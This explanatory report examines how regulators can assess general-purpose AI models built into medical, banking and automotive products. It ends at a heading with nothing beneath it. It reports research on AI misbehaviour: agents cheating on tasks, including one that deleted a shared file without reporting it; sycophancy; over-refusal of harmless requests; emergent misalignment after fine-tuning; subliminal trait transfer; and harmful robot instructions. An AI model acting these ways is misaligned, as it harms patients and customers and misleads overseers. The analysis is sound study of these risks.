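# Sector regulators and the general-purpose AI models inside regulated products

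## How a general-purpose model ends up inside a regulated product

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that companies then adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. EU law calls a foundation model a general-purpose AI model when it meets the legal definition. Training one costs so much that most firms use a model trained by another company. A medical software company, a bank or a carmaker can build such a model into a product and offer the product under its own name. In this report, the model developer is the company that trains the model, and the product maker is the company that builds it into a product or service.

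Health, finance and transport each have sector regulators, which decide what firms in their industry may sell and how they must behave. These regulators designed their methods for products whose makers knew, or could find out, what was inside them. When a product contains a foundation model, neither the product's maker nor the regulator can usually examine how the model came to behave as it does.

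### How developers train a model and product makers adapt it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are trained in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, images or audio, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. When the network gets an example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections, and it repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. The final strengths, called weights, form a very large file of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do with a given question. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds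 of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet specialised for any particular task.

Post-training makes the base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, and penalise the others. The resulting model follows instructions, declines some requests and favours certain ways of answering. The developer has usually made all of these choices before any particular hospital or bank is involved.

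The product maker then turns the model into a working system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. The cheapest way to steer the model is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software sends with every request. A clinical product's system prompt might tell the model to use fixed headings and never to name a drug that the doctor did not mention. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, points out that each organisation in the supply chain can add prompts and can see only the ones it wrote.

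When the model lacks facts, the product maker can supply them through retrieval. The software searches a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The collection may change every day without any change to the model.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by altering its weights. A product maker might, for example, train a general model further on a large set of X-ray images. The result still builds on the developer's training. Most products also have filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what they recognise as harmful. Filters catch much of the harmful material, but not all of it.

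### Renting a model or holding its weights

Many product makers never have a copy of the model they use. Their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to a computer run by the developer or a cloud company, which sends back answers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that the product maker pays per call, usually on the provider's standard terms, and that the provider keeps control of the technology after the product has gone on sale. The product maker can record what it sent and received, but for everything else it depends on what the developer chooses to tell it.

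The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The product maker can run such a model on its own machines, study its internal calculations, keep patient or customer data in-house and keep using one version for as long as it likes. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a correction, whereas a company that hosts a model can correct a flaw for every customer at once. Most developers that release weights also withhold the training data and training code. Private licences, under which a supplier gives the weights to one customer in confidence, leave out much the same material.

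| Arrangement | What the product maker can do | What usually stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, requests only | Send inputs and record outputs | Weights, training data, other companies' instructions |
| Rented, with fine-tuning | Also train the model on its own examples | The same |
| Weights in hand | Run, copy, alter and study the model | Training data and training code |
| Weights, data and code in hand | Study how the developer made the model | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

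Published documents fill the gap only in part. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and the inclusion of several companies for the first time. Developers disclosed least about their training data and the computing power behind their models, and the weights alone do not reveal either.

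### From the developer to the patient, customer or driver

The companies whose work goes into an AI product form its value chain. The chain runs from chip makers and data suppliers to the people who use the product; "upstream" means towards the suppliers and "downstream" towards the users. To map these links for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers and ran automated searches over news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards. They extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents.

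The AI supply chain looks more like a network than a chain. One company can train models, rent out computers and sell finished applications, and user data can flow back to developers to improve the model. This map of the supply chain is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals and the searches began with the big developers. Hospitals' purchases of software from small suppliers are probably among the parts it covers least.

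In a typical case, a developer trains a model and places it with a cloud host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. A product maker rents the model from the host, adds its own instructions and filters, and sells the result to a hospital, where a doctor uses it on a patient. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the product maker in such a case has a contract with the cloud host and may have none with the developer. Sometimes the product maker builds on another finished system, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT. Microsoft may then lack full information about GPT and so have less to pass on to the product maker.

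The developer has more bargaining power than the product maker, which may be unable to operate without the model but is only one of the developer's many customers.

### Three example products

Three invented products make these arrangements concrete.

**Product A** is a clinical assistant that summarises consultations for the patient's record and suggests how urgent each case is. Its maker, a medical software company, rents a general chat model through a cloud host and never holds the weights. The company writes the instructions and retrieves local clinical guidelines. Regulators may treat the two functions differently. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its first advisory meeting on digital health in 2024, the trade publication MedTech Dive listed writing clinical notes among the uses of generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content) that the agency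 did not regulate. A suggestion about urgency affects how soon a patient gets care far more directly than a note does. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on sale used generative AI in a regulated way, so Product A is slightly ahead of the American market.

**Product B** is a bank assistant that drafts replies to complaints and ranks requests from customers in financial hardship, so that staff open the most urgent ones first. The bank builds it on a rented model, so it is both the product maker and the regulated firm. Customers never deal with the model directly, but a low rank could leave someone waiting while their arrears grow.

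**Product C** is a car that uses two models. The carmaker adapts its driving software from a supplier's model, which was pre-trained on large amounts of recorded driving, and runs the software on a computer in the car. The voice assistant uses a general chat model that the carmaker rents and the car connects to over the mobile network.

The two models in Product C may have different legal standing. The EU's AI Act reserves the term "general-purpose" for models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A chat model easily meets this definition. The driving model may not, because it only drives, though engineers may well call it a foundation model since it is trained on broad data and could be used in many vehicles. Usage outside the law is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts robotics and navigation models as general-purpose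 AI.

### How regulators have checked products

The traditional method starts from a stated purpose. A device maker writes down what its product is for, tests the finished product against that purpose, and keeps a design file recording how each decision serves it. It also keeps records of the parts it buys, so that an investigator can trace a faulty sensor to its supplier and batch. In Europe, a vehicle needs type approval before sale, which is an official certificate that a type of vehicle or component meets the rules. Banks do something comparable, called model risk management, for the quantitative models they rely on. They document each model, have staff who did not build it check it, and monitor how it performs.

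Earlier medical AI suited this method quite well. A conventional tool for finding pneumonia learns from thousands of images on which radiologists have marked the disease by hand, so the data, the purpose and the test all concern pneumonia. Foundation models in radiology learn from millions of images, most of them unlabeled. Nina Kottler of the practice Radiology Partners told MedTech Dive that building a traditional model might take six months, while new versions of a foundation model can take weeks. This partly explains why device companies want them.

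Under existing rules, regulators have already cleared some products built on foundation models. The FDA cleared a rib-fracture tool that the company Aidoc built on its own foundation model. To use this clearance route, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already eligible for sale, and Aidoc compared the tool with an older version of the same tool. This worked because Aidoc owned the model and had narrowed it to one task with a checkable answer.

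Product A has neither advantage. The model's developer trained it for no particular purpose, so no design file connects the training to the sorting of patients. A consultation can contain almost anything, and the model can word a summary in countless ways, so even a large test covers only a sample of what will happen in use. The component record may contain only a name and a version number. Yet the component can affect when the product refuses to answer, what content it permits and how it formats its output, as the law firm Hall Render noted in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The device maker may have little access to information about the component.

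The FDA assesses the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. In an August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asked whether its usual tools are enough for that. The agency is seeking comments on the paper, which has no force as guidance.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues call the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows which firms it deals with, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but it may know nothing about the chain beyond that. The maker of Product A knows its cloud host and can name the developer, but it probably cannot say who rated the answers during post-training, or whether any of those people had medical knowledge. The hospital may not know which model it is using.

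Developers may know just as little about what happens downstream, such as whether somebody is using their model's answers to decide which patient a doctor sees first. Commercial secrecy is part of the reason, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), but a company may also not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' work is combined. Suppose the model in Product B tends to treat long, well-written letters as more serious. That hardly matters when it drafts replies to complaints, but if the bank then uses it to rank hardship requests, people who write badly could end up last. The bank would have no reason to suspect this problem, which the developer had no reason to test for.

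To assess such a risk, a company needs to know how the developer made the model and how the product maker uses it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company knows enough about both, and that this makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". They base this on how these chains work, not on measurements, and the claim is probably too strong for a product maker that can test its finished product thoroughly. The bank could discover the bias towards well-written letters by ranking requests that differ only in style, if it thought to look. Cobbe and colleagues also suggest ways to help companies see further along the chain, such as having providers check who their customers are and what they intend, though they doubt that any of this will be easy.

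Holding the weights helps with part of the problem. The maker of Product C can keep one version of the driving model and test it on as many simulated junctions as its budget allows, which it cannot do with a rented chat model that the developer may alter. But the carmaker cannot find out what the supplier's recorded driving contained, or which roads or kinds of weather were missing, unless the supplier agrees to say. A vehicle authority that asks the carmaker will learn no more than the carmaker has.

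## What a product inherits from the model inside it

Inherited behaviour is behaviour that comes from the underlying model's training and that the product maker did not choose. If the maker of Product A, the clinical assistant, picks a model because it writes in short sentences, that style comes from training but is not inherited, because the maker chose it. If training also makes the assistant underrate the symptoms of patients who apologise for wasting the doctor's time, that behaviour is inherited. Good behaviour can be inherited too. A product maker that counts on the model to refuse dangerous requests is relying on another company's safety training.

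Other faults start with the product maker. It might instruct the model to leave out anything the doctor did not confirm aloud, or its retrieval software might fetch an outdated guideline. Some faults arise only from the combination of model and product. Suppose a model tends to drop the last items when it shortens a list, and the product maker limits summaries to five lines. The summary could then omit a penicillin allergy at the end of a patient's list. The model would keep the whole list if there were no limit, and a different model would fit it into five lines.

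### The swap test

A product maker can often find the source of a fault by experiment, without seeing inside the model. It first replaces the model and keeps everything else the same, including the instructions, documents, filters and test cases. It then puts the original model back and changes the rest. The full test covers all four combinations, including the unchanged product and a version with both changes.

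In a hypothetical set of recorded consultations, Product A rates 12% of urgent patients as routine. The invented figures below show the error rate expected under each explanation.

| Combination tested | Fault inherited | Fault introduced by the product maker | Fault from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original set-up | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| New model, original set-up | 3% | 12% | 3% |
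| Original model, new set-up | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| New model, new set-up | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Let E(M, R) be the error rate of a product with model M and remaining components R. Replacing model M₁ with M₂ lowers the error rate by E(M₁, R₁) − E(M₂, R₁) in the original set-up, R₁, and by E(M₁, R₂) − E(M₂, R₂) in the new one, R₂. If the fault is inherited from the model, the improvement is 9 points in both set-ups. If the fault comes from combining the model with the original instructions, the improvement is 9 points in the original set-up and zero in the new one.

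Real results will be harder to interpret. If the error rate stays at 12% in all four rows, the new model may have the same fault as the old one, or the recordings may not contain enough information for anyone to judge urgency. Choosing a replacement from another developer makes a shared fault less likely. Instructions that suit one model may also confuse another, so a new fault after the swap is weak evidence about the original one. A developer could also spoil the comparison by updating a rented model halfway through.

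*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models by putting each in charge of the same simulated hospital robot. The role description, patient room and 11 robot skills were the same for every model. The models then received 270 harmful instructions, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." A separate model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, 54.4% of responses did. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones.

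In the second half of the test, Nakao and Takemoto kept some of the least safe models and added a safety reminder to the prompt. Violations fell only modestly, so the choice of model mattered much more in this experiment than the reminder did. But the robot was simulated, and its users gave plainly harmful orders, which the doctors using Product A would seldom give.

### Gaps in the training data and habits from post-training

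A model may do badly on situations that its training material seldom covers. If most descriptions of heart attacks in that material mention crushing chest pain, the model in Product A may underestimate the risk to a patient who reports only nausea and tiredness. Retrieval is of limited help here, because the software has to identify the heart attack guideline as relevant before it can fetch it. For Product C, the car, the gap could be snow or unlit rural roads.

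Pre-training can also leave unwanted patterns in a model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that became more active when four open-weight models learned to misbehave. Strengthening a single feature made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a hospital's assistant carries traces of fiction that nobody would think to mention in a medical device's design file, although it does not prove that the models would have behaved better without those stories.

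Post-training also adds habits. Developers reward answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right, so a model can learn to agree with them, a habit known as sycophancy. A sycophantic model might accept a doctor's remark that a pain is "probably indigestion" and lower the urgency rating. Post-training can also lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. A customer of the bank in Product B might mention suicidal thoughts in a hardship request, and a model that avoids the subject could decline to rank the letter, which is the one staff most need to see. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful instructions. To measure over-refusal, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and counted how often the models still refused.

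Reinforcement learning can also lead models to cheat. A model that earns rewards for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary work when acting as agents (carrying out tasks with software tools). Each model's score is the share of its runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

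| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a product maker cannot judge a model by its developer. Small differences mean little because each scenario was repeated only a few times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A good score on cheating also does not guarantee a good score on other measures. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

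Product A only writes summaries and suggests a rating, so these percentages do not predict its error rate. They would matter more if its maker let it book appointments or close cases. An assistant given a target for clearing the queue could meet that target by marking patients it has not helped as dealt with.

### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning makes responsibility harder to assign, because the resulting behaviour may depend on both the product maker's examples and the developer's model.

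*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on a few deliberately harmful examples could undo much of a model's safety training, and that ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several follow-ups. In one, a Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school mathematics problems. In another, the harmless examples that weakened safety most were those with mathematical formats, bullet points or lists, and hospital records contain many lists.

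The results for medical models vary widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used high-risk medical questions to compare general models with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for medicine. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of unsafe responses was 1.6% before fine-tuning, 61.2% in a medical version called UltraMedical, and 4.8% in another medical version. Both teams wanted a better medical model, so the difference probably comes from how they trained it. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models, including UltraMedical's, with their general counterparts on the robot task and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training.

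*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with the choice of safety test and of the program that judges the answers. Some fine-tuned models answered safety questions incoherently, and automated judges were unreliable on such answers. A product maker that reads that fine-tuning is safe, or dangerous, should therefore check how the researchers measured safety.

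In these cases, the product loses a safeguard that it had inherited. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for the documents that developers publish with their models. According to one entry, safety properties do not automatically pass to derived models. The maker of Product A could check this by running the same safety questions before and after any fine-tuning.

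### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to subjects much closer to the regulated sectors. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, then tested each copy on 44 other prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did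 not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the suggestions from a copy fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to characters the model learned during pre-training. Inside GPT-4o they found a feature most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They argue that the easiest way for a model to learn to give bad advice is to imitate the kind of character who gives it, and that this character also behaves badly in other ways.

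A company that trains a model on its own records needs to know how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in training sets of 6,000. For health, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong; for code it took three quarters. The suspicious internal feature was already more active at 5%, when ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. A hospital is unlikely to have records that are a quarter wrong, but a bank could come closer if it trained Product B on old complaint replies from a period when staff routinely gave customers the wrong rules.

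Later work has confirmed the effect for bad advice but found it to be more limited for code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Only two showed the effect consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen for interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

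Reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned. This is partly unsurprising, because a test of general safety overlaps with patient safety. A drop in truthfulness on other subjects is better evidence that the effect spreads, and this happened in 7 of the 12 models.

Small models can also become misaligned when trained on bad advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from three families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on wrong advice about careers, education and cars, and all of them became misaligned. OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Training on a random 5% of those examples, about 295, had much the same effect. The most harmful examples differed from model to model, so a dataset that one company has used safely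 could still misalign a different base model.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of misalignment on questions outside the field of training: 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would score on particular questions afterward. Under the swap test, emergent misalignment is a fault from the combination, because the product maker supplies the bad examples and the inherited model affects how far the damage spreads.

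Schreiber and Goldstein regard the problem as avoidable, and they have good evidence for code. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. For GPT-4o, where customers cannot stop training partway, slower training removed about three quarters of the effect. But with the medical data, early stopping never prevented misalignment while keeping that much of the skill.

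Repair may be easier. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned answers from the GPT-4o copy that had learned insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Repair is not always complete. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that handles images still gave a stereotyped answer after further training on harmless data, though its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55.

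### Subliminal learning

Companies often train a small, cheap model on the output of a large one, a practice called distillation. The maker of Product C might do this to get a voice assistant that runs inside the car. The small model, or student, can acquire traits from the large one, or teacher, even if the training text seems unrelated to those traits.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on them. Then they ask the student about animals. If it now favours cats, subliminal learning has occurred. Filtering the training text for mentions of cats does not prevent this.

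Early experiments suggested that a preference could pass from teacher to student only if both started from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using families of small open models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. They trained control students on numbers generated by a teacher without the preference, and counted a transfer when a student favoured its own teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did. The figures below are for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

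| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect does not need a shared origin, but it is far stronger with one. Part of the explanation is how often each number appears in the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's series with random numbers that matched those frequencies, and these still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia model family, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

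The experiment weakens the common reassurance that a product maker can avoid a model's faults by using only the model's text and reading that text carefully. Careful reading may not be enough if the maker's own model descends from the same base. However, the experiment concerned a preference for bears in a tiny model, so it does not show that a car's voice assistant will acquire something dangerous.

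### When products fail together

Two products from different makers can make the same mistake because they contain the same model. Such correlated failures make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two clinical assistants each misjudge 2% of urgent patients. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same patient in 0.04% of cases. More generally, if both have error rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1%, roughly 25 times the independent figure. A hospital that bought the second assistant to check the first would get much less protection than it expected.

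Many models are derived from the same base model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. A buyer may not be able to tell from a derivative's name which base model it came from. The count does not show how often the derivatives make the same errors, since fine-tuning can remove an inherited fault from one and leave it in another. Banks' dependence on a few suppliers makes them more likely to use the same models.

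Products with different models may still fail on the same cases. Nakao and Takemoto found that models had more trouble refusing instructions to tamper with a medical device or delay an emergency response, which can sound plausible, than instructions to smash equipment. Two models that each fail on 72.8% of the same 270 instructions must both fail on at least 45.6% of them, because their failure rates add up to more than 100%. At the proprietary models' median failure rate of 23.7%, the overlap could be anything from zero to 23.7%. To find the actual overlap, a researcher has to compare the models' answers case by case, because average scores don't show which cases each model failed. A hospital could do this with its own cases before paying for a second assistant.

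### From the laboratory to products in use

How far these findings apply to a product depends first on what its maker does with the model. Products A and B use rented models without fine-tuning, so emergent misalignment and subliminal learning could affect them only through the developer's training. Gaps in the data, flattery, refusals and cheating are more likely problems for these products. Retrieval, filters and staff who read the output may catch some of these problems before they do harm, but the experiments tested models without these protections.

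The carmaker fine-tunes its driving model, but nearly all of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from models that produce text. A driving model has no obvious counterpart to the villain in a story. It might still become less cautious when the carmaker trains it on new roads, much as chat models become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. The carmaker can check for this by rerunning its old simulated tests after each round of training.

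The emergent misalignment experiments also used deliberately wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on natural text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. That makes broad misalignment less likely in a competent company's product. The less noticeable loss of safety training can happen without bad data, so it is probably the greater risk for a medical software company that fine-tunes a model.

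## What inspecting a model means, and what testing the product can show

Testing a product means giving it inputs and judging its outputs. Inspecting a model means examining its weights, training data, training records or the developer's internal tests. A hospital can test Product A, the clinical assistant, on a thousand recorded consultations without asking the developer for anything, but it needs the developer's agreement to inspect the model.

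### Degrees of access

Auditors borrow their terms for access from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains the main ones. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and inspect its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

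| What the auditor can see | Questions it helps to answer | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often does the product fail on these cases? Does it fail some groups more than others? | Anyone who can use the product, including a regulator |
| Outputs with probabilities | How close did the model come to a different answer? | The developer, and customers whose supplier offers it |
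| Weights and activations | What information does the model hold internally? Can fine-tuning bring back abilities that training suppressed? | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Training data and internal records | What did the training leave out? Where did a fault come from? What did the developer already know? | The developer |

Seeing the model's probabilities can save a lot of testing. If Product A rates a patient as routine, a tester who sees only the output cannot tell whether the model gave that rating a probability of 99% or 51%. The tester would have to run the same consultation many times to find out.

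A product maker also has its own records, including usage logs, its instructions to the model and the documents its software retrieves. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls access to these records grey-box access, although they include nothing from inside the model. Readers of a "grey-box audit" therefore need to check what the auditor saw. Developers do not see everything either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

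*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators see only a model's outputs. They also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while an EU code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most models. These evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks, so a bank or a device maker can't assume that any of them checked how the model handles a hardship request or a list of symptoms.

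Developers worry that deeper access would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or having auditors work in a secure room on site, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants.

### Inspection and understanding

Even a developer that has all of this cannot fully explain its model. Most of what the model does comes from billions of weights acting together, and no single weight determines how urgent the model rates chest pain.

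Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed at a cause and then found it in the training data, where some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Anthropic had these faulty examples all along, but its staff knew where to look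 only after they had seen the strange behaviour and examined the model with the new method.

The tool's descriptions capture only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and they sometimes include invented details, such as quotations that are not in the text. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. A law could give a regulator the same access as Anthropic, but that access would not provide explanations that Anthropic itself does not have.

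### The argument for testing only the finished product

If inspection is hard to get and hard to interpret, a regulator might reasonably do without it. Google took a similar line in 2021 while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, and gave the auditing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

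1. Regulators care about how a product behaves in use.
2. Tests can sample that use well.
3. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.
4. The product stays the same after the tests.

When regulators decide whether to approve a product, they care mostly about its outputs. A wrong urgency rating does a patient the same harm whatever happened inside the model. Output testing also examines the actual system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on these grounds that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and leaves open when it needs more.

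But regulators also investigate failures and judge whether a repair will last. Casper and colleagues argue that output testing helps little with this, because the main remedy it suggests is to train the model on the cases it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Some people also have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. If a customer of the bank in Product B asks why her hardship request was ranked last, the bank can edit parts of her letter and see whether the ranking changes. It should not rely only on asking the model, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning often fails to match how it reached the answer.

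### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose Product A handles 3,000 test consultations without one dangerous error. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000, or about 1 in 1,000.

Medical researchers use the same shortcut for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the "rule of three": if none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*.

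At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million consultations would produce about 1,000 dangerous errors. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule that rate out. The maker would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in a million. One failure in the original 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

Runs are often not independent. If the maker has only 300 recorded consultations and runs each one ten times, the repeats provide much less information than new patients would. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 545 independent runs. The bound becomes roughly 1 in 180, or about 5,500 errors in a million uses.

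None of this arithmetic helps if the test cases differ from real ones. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on questions from medical exams and similar sources. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Accuracy fell most for the two models built for medicine. Doctors do not give Product A four options to choose from, so its maker should put little weight on a multiple-choice score.

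*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to get more from a limited number of tests. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number of queries expected in use. This can reveal a risk before any failure occurs, but it assumes future queries will resemble the test queries.

Output testing works well when the inputs are few and well defined. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group. The AI model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, seeing only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72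 audits of flawed copies, and a simple script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks barely improved its description of them.

The auditor also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check, though most of these were real irregularities too small to count as problems. The planted flaws were large, with the models underestimating risk for groups that made up 6% to 13% of patients. Product A takes in free conversation, so an auditor would have no list of 25 inputs to work through, and a flaw in it could affect far fewer people.

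### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

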